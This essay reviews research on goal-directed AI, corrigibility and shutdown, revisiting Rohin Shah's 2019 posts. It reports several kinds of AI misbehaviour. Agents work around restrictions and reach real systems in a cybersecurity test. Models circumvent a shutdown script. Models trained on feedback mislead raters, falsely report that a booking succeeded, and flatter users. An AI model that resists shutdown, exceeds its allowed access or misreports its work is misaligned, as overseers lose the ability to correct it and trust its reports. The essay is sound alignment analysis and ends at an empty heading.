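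By the August interview he had a more definite idea of how this might happen. Developers would train an AI on a huge variety of tasks, leaving fewer situations unfamiliar and removing much of the difficulty he had raised in January. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, is slow and crude, so he expected it to produce a system that did its own optimizing, called a mesa-optimizer, much as evolution produced people. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence within two decades from roughly current techniques at 30 to 40%, and the chance that it would then be a mesa-optimizer at about 70%. He still expected a jumble of learned habits and aims that nobody could separate neatly into a goal and an intelligence serving it.

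This helps explain why he later told Kosoy that powerful AI seemed more likely to be goal-directed than he had once thought. He added that he certainly didn't think safety meant giving up goal-directedness altogether, and doubted he had thought so when he wrote the series.

### What agents could do by late 2026

Developers later trained language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, especially in coding and mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the resulting agents by their time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

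Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the figure at about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months.

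METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent pursues one aim for a week. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

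METR designed its older tasks to be self-contained, and agents do less well at ordinary work inside a company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such company data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

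None of this has stopped people from using agents. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. This is close to Shah's picture, in which a person assigns the day's work. But OpenAI is trying to change this division of labor, as the economic argument predicts. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

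Shah's doubts about the chief executive have held up better than his doubts about reinforcement learning in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a company takes a lot of judgment, and the results can take years. But Shah had expected poor generalization to limit the method, and training on many short tasks has made agents much more capable than the systems he was describing in 2019.

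### How fully models pursue the goals they get

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, put numbers on how fully language models use their abilities. Shah was one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A score of 1 means that a model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A tower of two blocks picked at random is 15 cm high on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average only 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 of the 2 cm it could have gained over chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

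The researchers estimated each model's capability by testing it on the parts of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well there. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with each of three numbers of blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
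|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an unreliable ruler, then stack the tallest two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
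| Combined | Also measure the blocks first | All of the above |

Most models fell short of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step toward something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

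The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. A separate test of how readily they rebuilt a falling tower gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models. But all eight were old by December 2026, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents METR was testing a year and a half later.

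*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes checking whether behavior is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. This rules out the twitching robot's made-to-fit utility function, which gives reward at every step. Xu and Rivera tested the idea only in toy environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model finding its way across a grid. The researchers found a rough map inside the model, with its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. This is better evidence of a goal than a good score alone, but the researchers had chosen the goal, which was a square on the grid.

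### A task or a lasting goal

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had worked around restrictions. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had minimal effects outside the company. A more serious case came from a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

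These agents treated a restriction as an obstacle to the task, much as the robot sent for coffee might treat someone reaching for its off switch. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic partly blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and also blamed its own operational security. Such behavior seems rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which did not include the institute's test, and found four cases of unauthorized access to real systems and nothing else as severe. In those four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so it is hard to tell how much harm they would knowingly have done.

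An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is goal-directed in Shah's sense, at least until the task ends, but it may have no goal afterward. To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to see the agent pursue the same goal across unrelated tasks, ideally when doing so made it do worse at the assigned task. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt.

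A commenter asked Shah whether a system that learned to value something because it brought reward might go on valuing it in later episodes. Shah answered that a system that spent one episode making money for the next would earn less reward, so training would select against it. This argument applies only if the lasting goal reduces the system's reward during training, so training would not select against a goal that never conflicts with the training tasks.

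The distinction also matters less as tasks get longer. An agent that forgets everything at the end of the day has one day to gather resources or get around its overseers, while an agent assigned to run a company for ten years has ten years to do so.

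## January 2019: proposed designs for capable AI without long-term goals

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the last essay of the second chapter, Shah named three designs that might replace goal-directed AI. He thought some safety properties could come from how a system reasons instead of what it maximizes. It would then make no sense to ask what happens if the designers "get the utility function slightly wrong." He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out such a system, not that he knew how to build one.

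### Three designs and a battery

Suppose a lab wants to know why its new battery loses capacity after 300 charges, and gives an AI a year to find out. In month four, the head of the lab decides to cancel the project. An AI that maximizes the chance of finding the cause has a reason to keep her from canceling, perhaps by exaggerating its progress.

Shah's first design takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It plans and runs experiments, but it doesn't take apart the staff's laptops for spare battery cells. It also lets the head cancel an instruction, because it understands that people want to be able to do so. Shah suggests that such a system could infer and follow human norms, which he thinks are probably much easier to infer than values. The drawback is that it will reject any plan people would find crazy, even if the plan would have worked.

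The second design is corrigible AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for it in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. In the battery project, it would report a failed experiment even if the report made cancellation more likely, and would tell someone if its off switch had stopped working. Shah refers readers to Christiano's version, in which the AI chooses each action according to whether the person it works for would approve. Christiano expected most people to approve of an AI that keeps them informed and in control. The overseers' judgment limits how useful such an AI can be, since they may not approve of a good experiment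 they don't understand.

The third design, Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, divides the work among many systems with short, limited jobs. One service might have an hour to plan the tests of the battery's electrolyte, and another an hour to carry out the next step and leave instructions for its successor. Each service may pursue a goal, but only until its hour is up, so none of them gains anything from keeping the project alive after month four. The head can cancel the project by not starting the next service. The lab loses continuity, because whatever one service learns reaches the next only through its notes. Another weakness is that a planner can write a year-long plan in an hour. If the plan includes talking the head out of canceling, the other services may carry that out step by step, although none of them has a goal that lasts a year.

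### Why Shah rejects the redescription

Shah acknowledges that all three designs have versions that maximize a single goal. The first system could maximize obedience to human orders, as long as it avoids anything people would reliably judge to be crazy. MIRI's account of corrigibility already seems to have this form. The services could maximize their total reward over all time instead of over the hour. Shah doesn't want these versions because they tempt people to argue again that a slightly wrong goal means big trouble. He thinks that would probably be true of a machine that can maximize any function its designers give it, but they don't have to build such a machine.

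In the battery project, this difference affects what the AI does. An AI that maximizes the number of orders it follows this year has a reason to prevent the cancellation, since it can't follow any orders afterward. An AI that checks each action against the current order just stops. Shah's earlier construction gives the second AI a utility function too, but someone would have to know what the AI does before writing that function.

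This answers the redescription, but engineers still have to train the AI. Until month four the two systems might behave identically and earn the same reward, so the lab couldn't tell from a good training record which one it had.

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that provides some evidence about common sense. They had thirteen language models solve a list of math problems, and partway through told them that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and kept solving problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown mattered more than every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers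 at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they also explained how to comply.

Thorstad attributes this result mostly to unclear instructions, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose. This reading is fair, but an assistant with the common sense Shah describes would not have needed the extra explanation. The models are also outdated.

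### Oracles and the Scientist AI

In the comments on Shah's essay, Steven Byrnes proposed adding an oracle that never thinks through the consequences of its own answers. If asked why the battery fades, it would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and give its best guess, without modeling what the lab will do next. He considered it an open question how to build an oracle like this. It couldn't deceive or manipulate anyone, because that requires modeling an answer's effect on people, whereas an oracle that aims to make its users' beliefs more accurate might choose an answer for that effect. Byrnes also suggested a model of the world so readable that people could browse it like an encyclopedia, for example to look up the causes of Alzheimer's disease.

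With an oracle, people still have to think of the questions and run the experiments, and they can also make it unsafe. Another commenter offered logic programs, which only search for proofs or disproofs of statements, as an example of AI without goals. Shah agreed, but pointed out that if someone asks such a program which action would maximize a function and then acts on the answer, the resulting behavior is goal-directed.

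*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a design for something close to Byrnes's oracle. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect and gives each a probability given the data. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and averages over the theories to estimate how likely the answer is to be true. The system treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate claims, so it can learn from a text without treating its claims as true.

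Research would proceed in a cycle. The system proposes experiments at random but favors the informative ones, people carry them out, and the results are added to the data. Suppose the system considers two theories of why the battery fades equally likely: the electrolyte is decomposing, or the cathode is cracking. If heat would speed up the fading with a probability of 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second, a heat test yields an average of 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, out of a possible 1. A test for which both theories make the same prediction yields none.

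Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why this system shouldn't develop goals. Training changes only its internal parameters, to fit a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for an effect on the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Each question also has a single correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer for its effect.

A forecast that influences the outcome it predicts breaks this last condition. If the head of the lab asks whether the project will succeed and cancels it when the forecast is poor, a high forecast and a low one might both come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the influence, but the head then gets a forecast for a situation she isn't in. Also, if the imagined situation contradicts what the system knows, its probability is zero, and the rules of probability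 then allow any answer.

The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the system as a guardrail to block any answer or action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail could also supervise ordinary agents, provided it is at least as capable as they are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that such a predictor can predict agents honestly without being an agent. But the argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, and doesn't rule out using the predictor as part of an agent.

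Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many human tasks require agency. The Scientist AI could speed up the battery project by choosing better experiments, but the lab would need people or an agent to run them, and using an agent would bring back the original problem.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) keep the goal-directed agent but give it a harmless goal that is easy to reach. The AI's only goal is to be shut down, and its makers put an obstacle in the way. For example, the lab could lock the off button in a safe and offer to open the safe once the AI has explained the battery.

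Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages for giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. Shutdown is much easier to define and reward than human flourishing. The goal also gives the AI less reason to gather resources. An AI that wants to have made at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to count them again or make more, but an AI that has shut down does nothing further. Finally, the goal works as a tripwire, because an AI that learns to hack will use the skill to open the safe and switch itself off.

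Soares and colleagues had objected in 2015 that an AI like this would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by threatening the lab or by annoying someone enough. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the lab could shut a misbehaving AI down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it can't do harm, so that doing the work becomes the quicker way to get shut down. They regard an early shutdown as a safe failure from which the designers can learn. But the AI has no goal of finding out why the battery fades. If a convincing false explanation is easier to produce than the true one, the AI will produce the false one, and the lab will open the safe.

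The design is least useful for the most capable AI systems. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, since it will shut down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI may get past any barrier and shut down at once. They suggest developers could use shutdown-seeking AI to test their methods and then deploy AI with other goals, but note that the deployed system would lack the tripwire. A shutdown-seeking AI may also resist attempts to change its goal, so it isn't fully corrigible.

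### An AI with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) makes practical use of the incomplete preferences he had defended against the coherence arguments. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly an agent's life up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

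These gaps are like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean only that the agent chooses at random between two such lives.

In real life, an agent can rarely choose how long it will run, only change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. When two options leave the same lengths possible, the agent adds up the utility it expects from each option at every length, without weighting the lengths by their probability:

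score of X = u(X | length 1) + u(X | length 2) + …

Suppose the battery AI produces one useful finding a month and expects to run for either four or twelve months. It could spend one of the first months making itself harder to shut down.

| | Works throughout | Spends a month resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Findings if it stops after 4 months | 4 | 3 |
| Findings if it runs for 12 months | 12 | 11 |
| Chance of running for 12 months | 50% | 90% |
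| Expected findings | 8 | 10.2 |
| Neutrality+ score | 16 | 14 |

An ordinary expected utility maximizer resists shutdown because 10.2 is more than 8. Thornley's agent keeps working because 16 is more than 14, and it behaves as if it could not affect when it is shut down. It does this even if its goals are bad, so Thornley offers the design as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to give an AI good values or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

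Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce POST. Their agents collected coins in grids of at most five squares by five, each with a button that postponed shutdown. An agent went through the same grid 32 times in a row, and its reward for a coin was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, i is the run's position in the sequence, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs of the same length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long run twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it a third time, but 1.11 times for switching to the short run. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

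They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that an agent collects for the length it chose. "Neutrality" is 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. These are the results on new grids and prompts:

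| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The new reward made the grid agents better at collecting coins in unfamiliar grids, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorizing the training grids. But their neutrality was far from perfect, since a score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time.

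Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts with a chance to influence a human overseer. One option offered more expected reward but reduced oversight. The other kept oversight and offered more reward for any given length. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the one with the new reward did so 47% of the time. That is a large improvement, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have chosen to influence the overseer, and 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had learned to pick at random. Cullen and colleagues plan to test directly whether agents with POST go on to follow Neutrality+.

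Thorstad's main objection is that people often want an agent to keep running, because it can do more good the longer it runs. If the danger in the battery project were a failing server instead of the head of the lab, then given the same figures, most people would want the AI to spend a month on repairs, but an agent that treats a breakdown like any other shutdown wouldn't. The usefulness scores don't count the good lost this way, because they compare an agent only with others that ran for the same time.

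Thorstad notes that the loss in the grids has no upper limit, since an agent that picks the length of its run at random will do so however many coins a longer run offers. The loss is at most half of what the agent could have collected when there are two equally likely lengths, but it can reach 90% when there are ten. Thornley replies that agents following Neutrality+ can still be useful, just as a person would be if they felt certain that they had no influence over when they die. That seems right for work that doesn't depend on keeping the agent running.

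Thorstad also doubts that such a drastic remedy is necessary. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still prefer to drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI that would rather finish a project may prefer to stop when asked, if it cares about what people want. But Thornley's design is meant for cases where training has failed to make the AI care.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

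Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, returned to instruction-following in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by current methods will have strange, inhuman motives and will therefore be catastrophic. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives will be strange, and he grants that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world worth almost nothing to us. But he thinks we can avoid building AI whose safety depends on having the right long-term values. An AI that follows instructions safely needs motives to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown, and he argues that those motives can be somewhat wrong without causing disaster.

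Carlsmith's model is a person who refuses to lie. Such a person asks whether this statement is a lie, and won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. If we described them as minimizing the number of lies they tell, we would wrongly predict that they would tell the one lie. Carlsmith wants AI to follow instructions in the same way, like the battery AI that just stops when the head cancels. This clearly illustrates Shah's distinction between building a property into the reasoning and maximizing it. The AI could still work toward a distant result when someone told it to, but only as part of following the instruction.

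To show why errors matter less here, Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI may still be honest in every situation that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples and both be trustworthy. He also gives the example of an image classifier that has learned a slightly odd concept of cats. It will still label most photographs correctly, but the image it scores as most catlike may not look like a cat at all. Rejecting bad actions seems to him more like labeling photographs than like creating the most catlike image. He says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong corrigibility.

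Carlsmith discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" objection at length. If an AI is working hard toward a distant result and can't lie to get there, it may find another harmful route that doesn't count as lying. Suppose the AI's sense of what is forbidden misses one harmful plan in 10,000. If the AI came across one harmful plan a day, it would miss one about every 27 years. But if it searches through a million harmful plans for the one that works best, about 100 will get past. When breaking the rules helps the AI reach its goal, the plan it picks may well be one of those. A motive that only has to label actions therefore needs a much lower error rate when a powerful search chooses which actions it labels.

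If the motive is too weak, the AI will lie when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the AI may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of breaking a rule. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for this reason. Even a well-balanced motive has a drawback, since an AI that won't break the law will find it harder to make money than less scrupulous competitors. His argument also offers no extra protection against an AI that only pretends to follow instructions during training.

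He is most hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, where people can still use outside controls to limit its opportunities to do harm. If such systems follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time, he expects them to do a great deal of useful work, including research on making their successors safe. He calls the same approach extremely dangerous for superintelligent AI with strange motives, and wants the safety research to find an alternative before anyone has to rely on that approach.

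## January 2019: learning limited goals and correcting them through continuing feedback

An AI that follows a person's instructions still has to work out what that person wants. In the third chapter, Shah considered systems that do this without learning human values in full. *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behavior people want in some domain, without expecting that behavior to carry over to new circumstances.

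Shah defines narrow value learning by what the AI does, whether or not it infers any preferences, so plain imitation counts. Learning from people's judgments of behavior also counts, and it can let a system outperform its teacher, because people can often recognize a good result they couldn't produce themselves. Domains range from a person's taste in food to their goals in life. If the domain covers every possible situation, narrow value learning becomes ambitious value learning plus a way to get the system to act on what it has learned.

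In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano classifies systems by the kind of goal they learn. A narrow learner learns the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what she would recognize as errors, but it doesn't replace her plans with very different ones. An ambitious learner learns her long-term goals and could keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow.

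Suppose a café owner has an AI order her milk. If it learns that she wants enough for Saturday's customers without pouring any away on Monday, both definitions call it narrow. If it only copies her past orders, it still meets Shah's definition, because the milk arrives, but not Christiano's, because it has learned none of her goals. The definitions also differ on an AI that learns she wants to keep control of her business and build up savings, and pursues those goals in every part of her life. Both goals are instrumental, so Christiano would call this AI narrow, while by Shah's definition it is very general. When a commenter raised the case of a system that only copies, Shah answered that a good enough imitator would need to learn the instrumental goals of its domain anyway. That is plausible for running a café but probably not for ordering milk.

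Christiano places his hopes in the broad instrumental goals. He grants that a clever machine could plan for the long term much better than people can, and that people will eventually want it to. But people also clearly want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources and understand the world better. An AI could use all its ingenuity on those goals and leave people to decide later what the resources are for. It wouldn't need a theory of which creatures matter or how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

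### Steering instead of planning

The owner wants dairy milk only because her customers drink it. If half of them switch to oat milk, an AI that keeps the fridge full of dairy is pursuing a goal she no longer has. In *Human-AI Interaction*, Shah makes the general point that instrumental goals change as the world does, so an AI that has learned only those goals and acts by itself for a long time needs continuing feedback to keep them up to date.

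He compares it with programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction along every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, and small errors would compound. Over a straight 600-kilometer course, a heading one degree off puts the car about 10 kilometers off course. If the car checks its position and corrects its heading every kilometer, the same error never puts it more than about 17 meters off. Control theorists can prove that some feedback controllers reach their target even against an adversary whose disturbances are limited in size. Without feedback, any given plan will usually fail under some disturbance.

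In this comparison, ambitious value learning is the plan made in advance, because the utility function has to determine what to do in every future situation. New technologies, and the changes in values that come with them, are the disturbances. Shah concluded that any proposal for safe AI needs some way to learn what people want in radically different circumstances, but not that a person must correct the AI every few minutes. Even a proposal that consults simulated people should give them experiences like those real people are having.

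The obvious design keeps an estimate of the reward function, updates it from feedback and always acts on the latest version. Shah saw that this gives the AI a reason to disable the feedback. If Monday's estimate rewards dairy milk and the owner is going to correct it on Tuesday, the best plan under Monday's estimate includes stopping her from making the correction. A commenter suggested teaching the AI that people disapprove of tampering so strongly that no gain could make up for it. Shah hadn't thought of this and found it promising. His own next step was to make the AI uncertain about the reward.

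People may also be unable to judge what a much more capable AI proposes. This didn't worry Shah much. He argued that by the time the questions are that hard, we will probably have answered the simpler ones and so avoided extinction, and that AI tools should help us with the rest. He worried more about a flaw in the driving comparison. The driver knows the destination is Los Angeles, but people don't fully know their own goals. The café owner may not have decided whether she wants a larger profit or a place where her neighbors like to sit. Somebody therefore has to look after how people find out what they want, as well as how the AI responds to what they say.

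Another commenter asked how the AI would notice that a goal had expired. If the dollar collapsed while the user was asleep, an AI that had learned to value dollars might sell everything else she owned to buy more. Shah admitted that by default it wouldn't notice. He was picturing slower changes, and hoped an AI unsure of what the user wanted would keep her options open. The commenter doubted that it could, since it is hard to say which options are worth keeping without some idea of what they are for. Shah then said he expected the AI to have a rough idea of people's ultimate values, for example that they don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering, without being able to turn it into a function to maximize. This concedes that the narrow learner needs some of the knowledge the ambitious learner was supposed to find, although a rough version may be enough if people can still correct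 it.

### What a correction means

An AI can learn from feedback only if it assumes something about how people produce it. In *The human side of interaction*, Shah gives the example of a reward function written by an engineer. An AI that takes the function literally assumes it is correct in every situation, though the engineer considered only a few. In one well-known case, engineers rewarded an AI for its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly, hitting the same targets. A method called inverse reward design assumes only that the reward produced good behavior in the environment where the engineer tested it. If a high score and winning the race went together there, the AI treats both as possible goals. When the two later conflict, it can ask for clarification or do something acceptable under either goal.

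Other kinds of feedback need other assumptions. Learning from demonstrations usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, which treats every mistake as noise. People asked to supply a reward often comment on the system's current behavior instead of scoring it consistently, so treating their praise as a reward to maximize misinterprets it.

All these assumptions are somewhat wrong, which Shah had treated in November as a major argument against ambitious value learning. He thought the problem might be smaller here, because the AI only has to learn some values about as well as people learn one another's. People can also change their behavior to fit the assumption. An engineer who knows that the AI will rely on a reward only where she tested it can test it thoroughly, and overseers can learn to give careful answers that avoid irreversible risks. Training a few hundred overseers this way is an ordinary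 management task, although nobody can train all human behavior to fit a model.

The best-known practical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by assuming that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people choose A. The engineers then train the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behavior. Within each round, the assistant is maximizing a fixed estimate of what people like, so the feedback continues only if the engineers keep collecting comparisons and repeating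 the process.

### Training on approval

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when raters have a slight preference for answers that agree with the user. In the idealized form of this training, the probability of each answer changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(strength × reward)

where the strength is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a user has a false belief, and the original model endorses it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting, training at strength 1 raises the 20% to 40%, and at strength 2 to 65%. A model that never agreed with the mistake to begin with would not change, because training of this kind amplifies a tendency that already exists.

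To measure how often reward models score agreement with a mistake above correction, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a mistake and used a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They then scored the answers with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model generate several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and rarer on the others. Human feedback therefore corrected the model on most questions but made it worse on a large minority. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer agrees with a false belief, but this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, so engineers have to know about the fault first.

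Raters also reward errors they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models invented supporting quotations and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

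The time limits made these figures worse than they would be under careful oversight, since nobody can read several thousand words in three minutes. The reward for programs was also based on passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human judgment. But companies collect much of their feedback from people in a hurry, and the models learned to mislead evaluators even though nobody designed the reward for that purpose.

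In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. In another, it played a therapist to people tempted by drugs or violence, and learned to encourage them if that earned approval. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward encouragement, it learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave everyone else proper advice. Adding safety training helped little. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but subtler manipulation sometimes remained. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not detect the harmful behavior.

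Another language model played the users, and the descriptions made the vulnerable ones easy to spot, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. It does expose a gap in Shah's reassurance about feedback. He expected people to struggle with questions that were too hard for them, but the simulated users got an easy question wrong, whether a ticket existed, because they couldn't see what the tool had done.

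OpenAI encountered a milder version in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it and no test measured flattery. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

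OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company had announced the full withdrawal by the end of the month. Feedback caused the fault, because the ratings used in training favored agreeable answers. Feedback also led to its removal within days, because the people watching the released model could still object and replace it. This correction worked because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI still had the previous version.

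### Preferences that the AI changes

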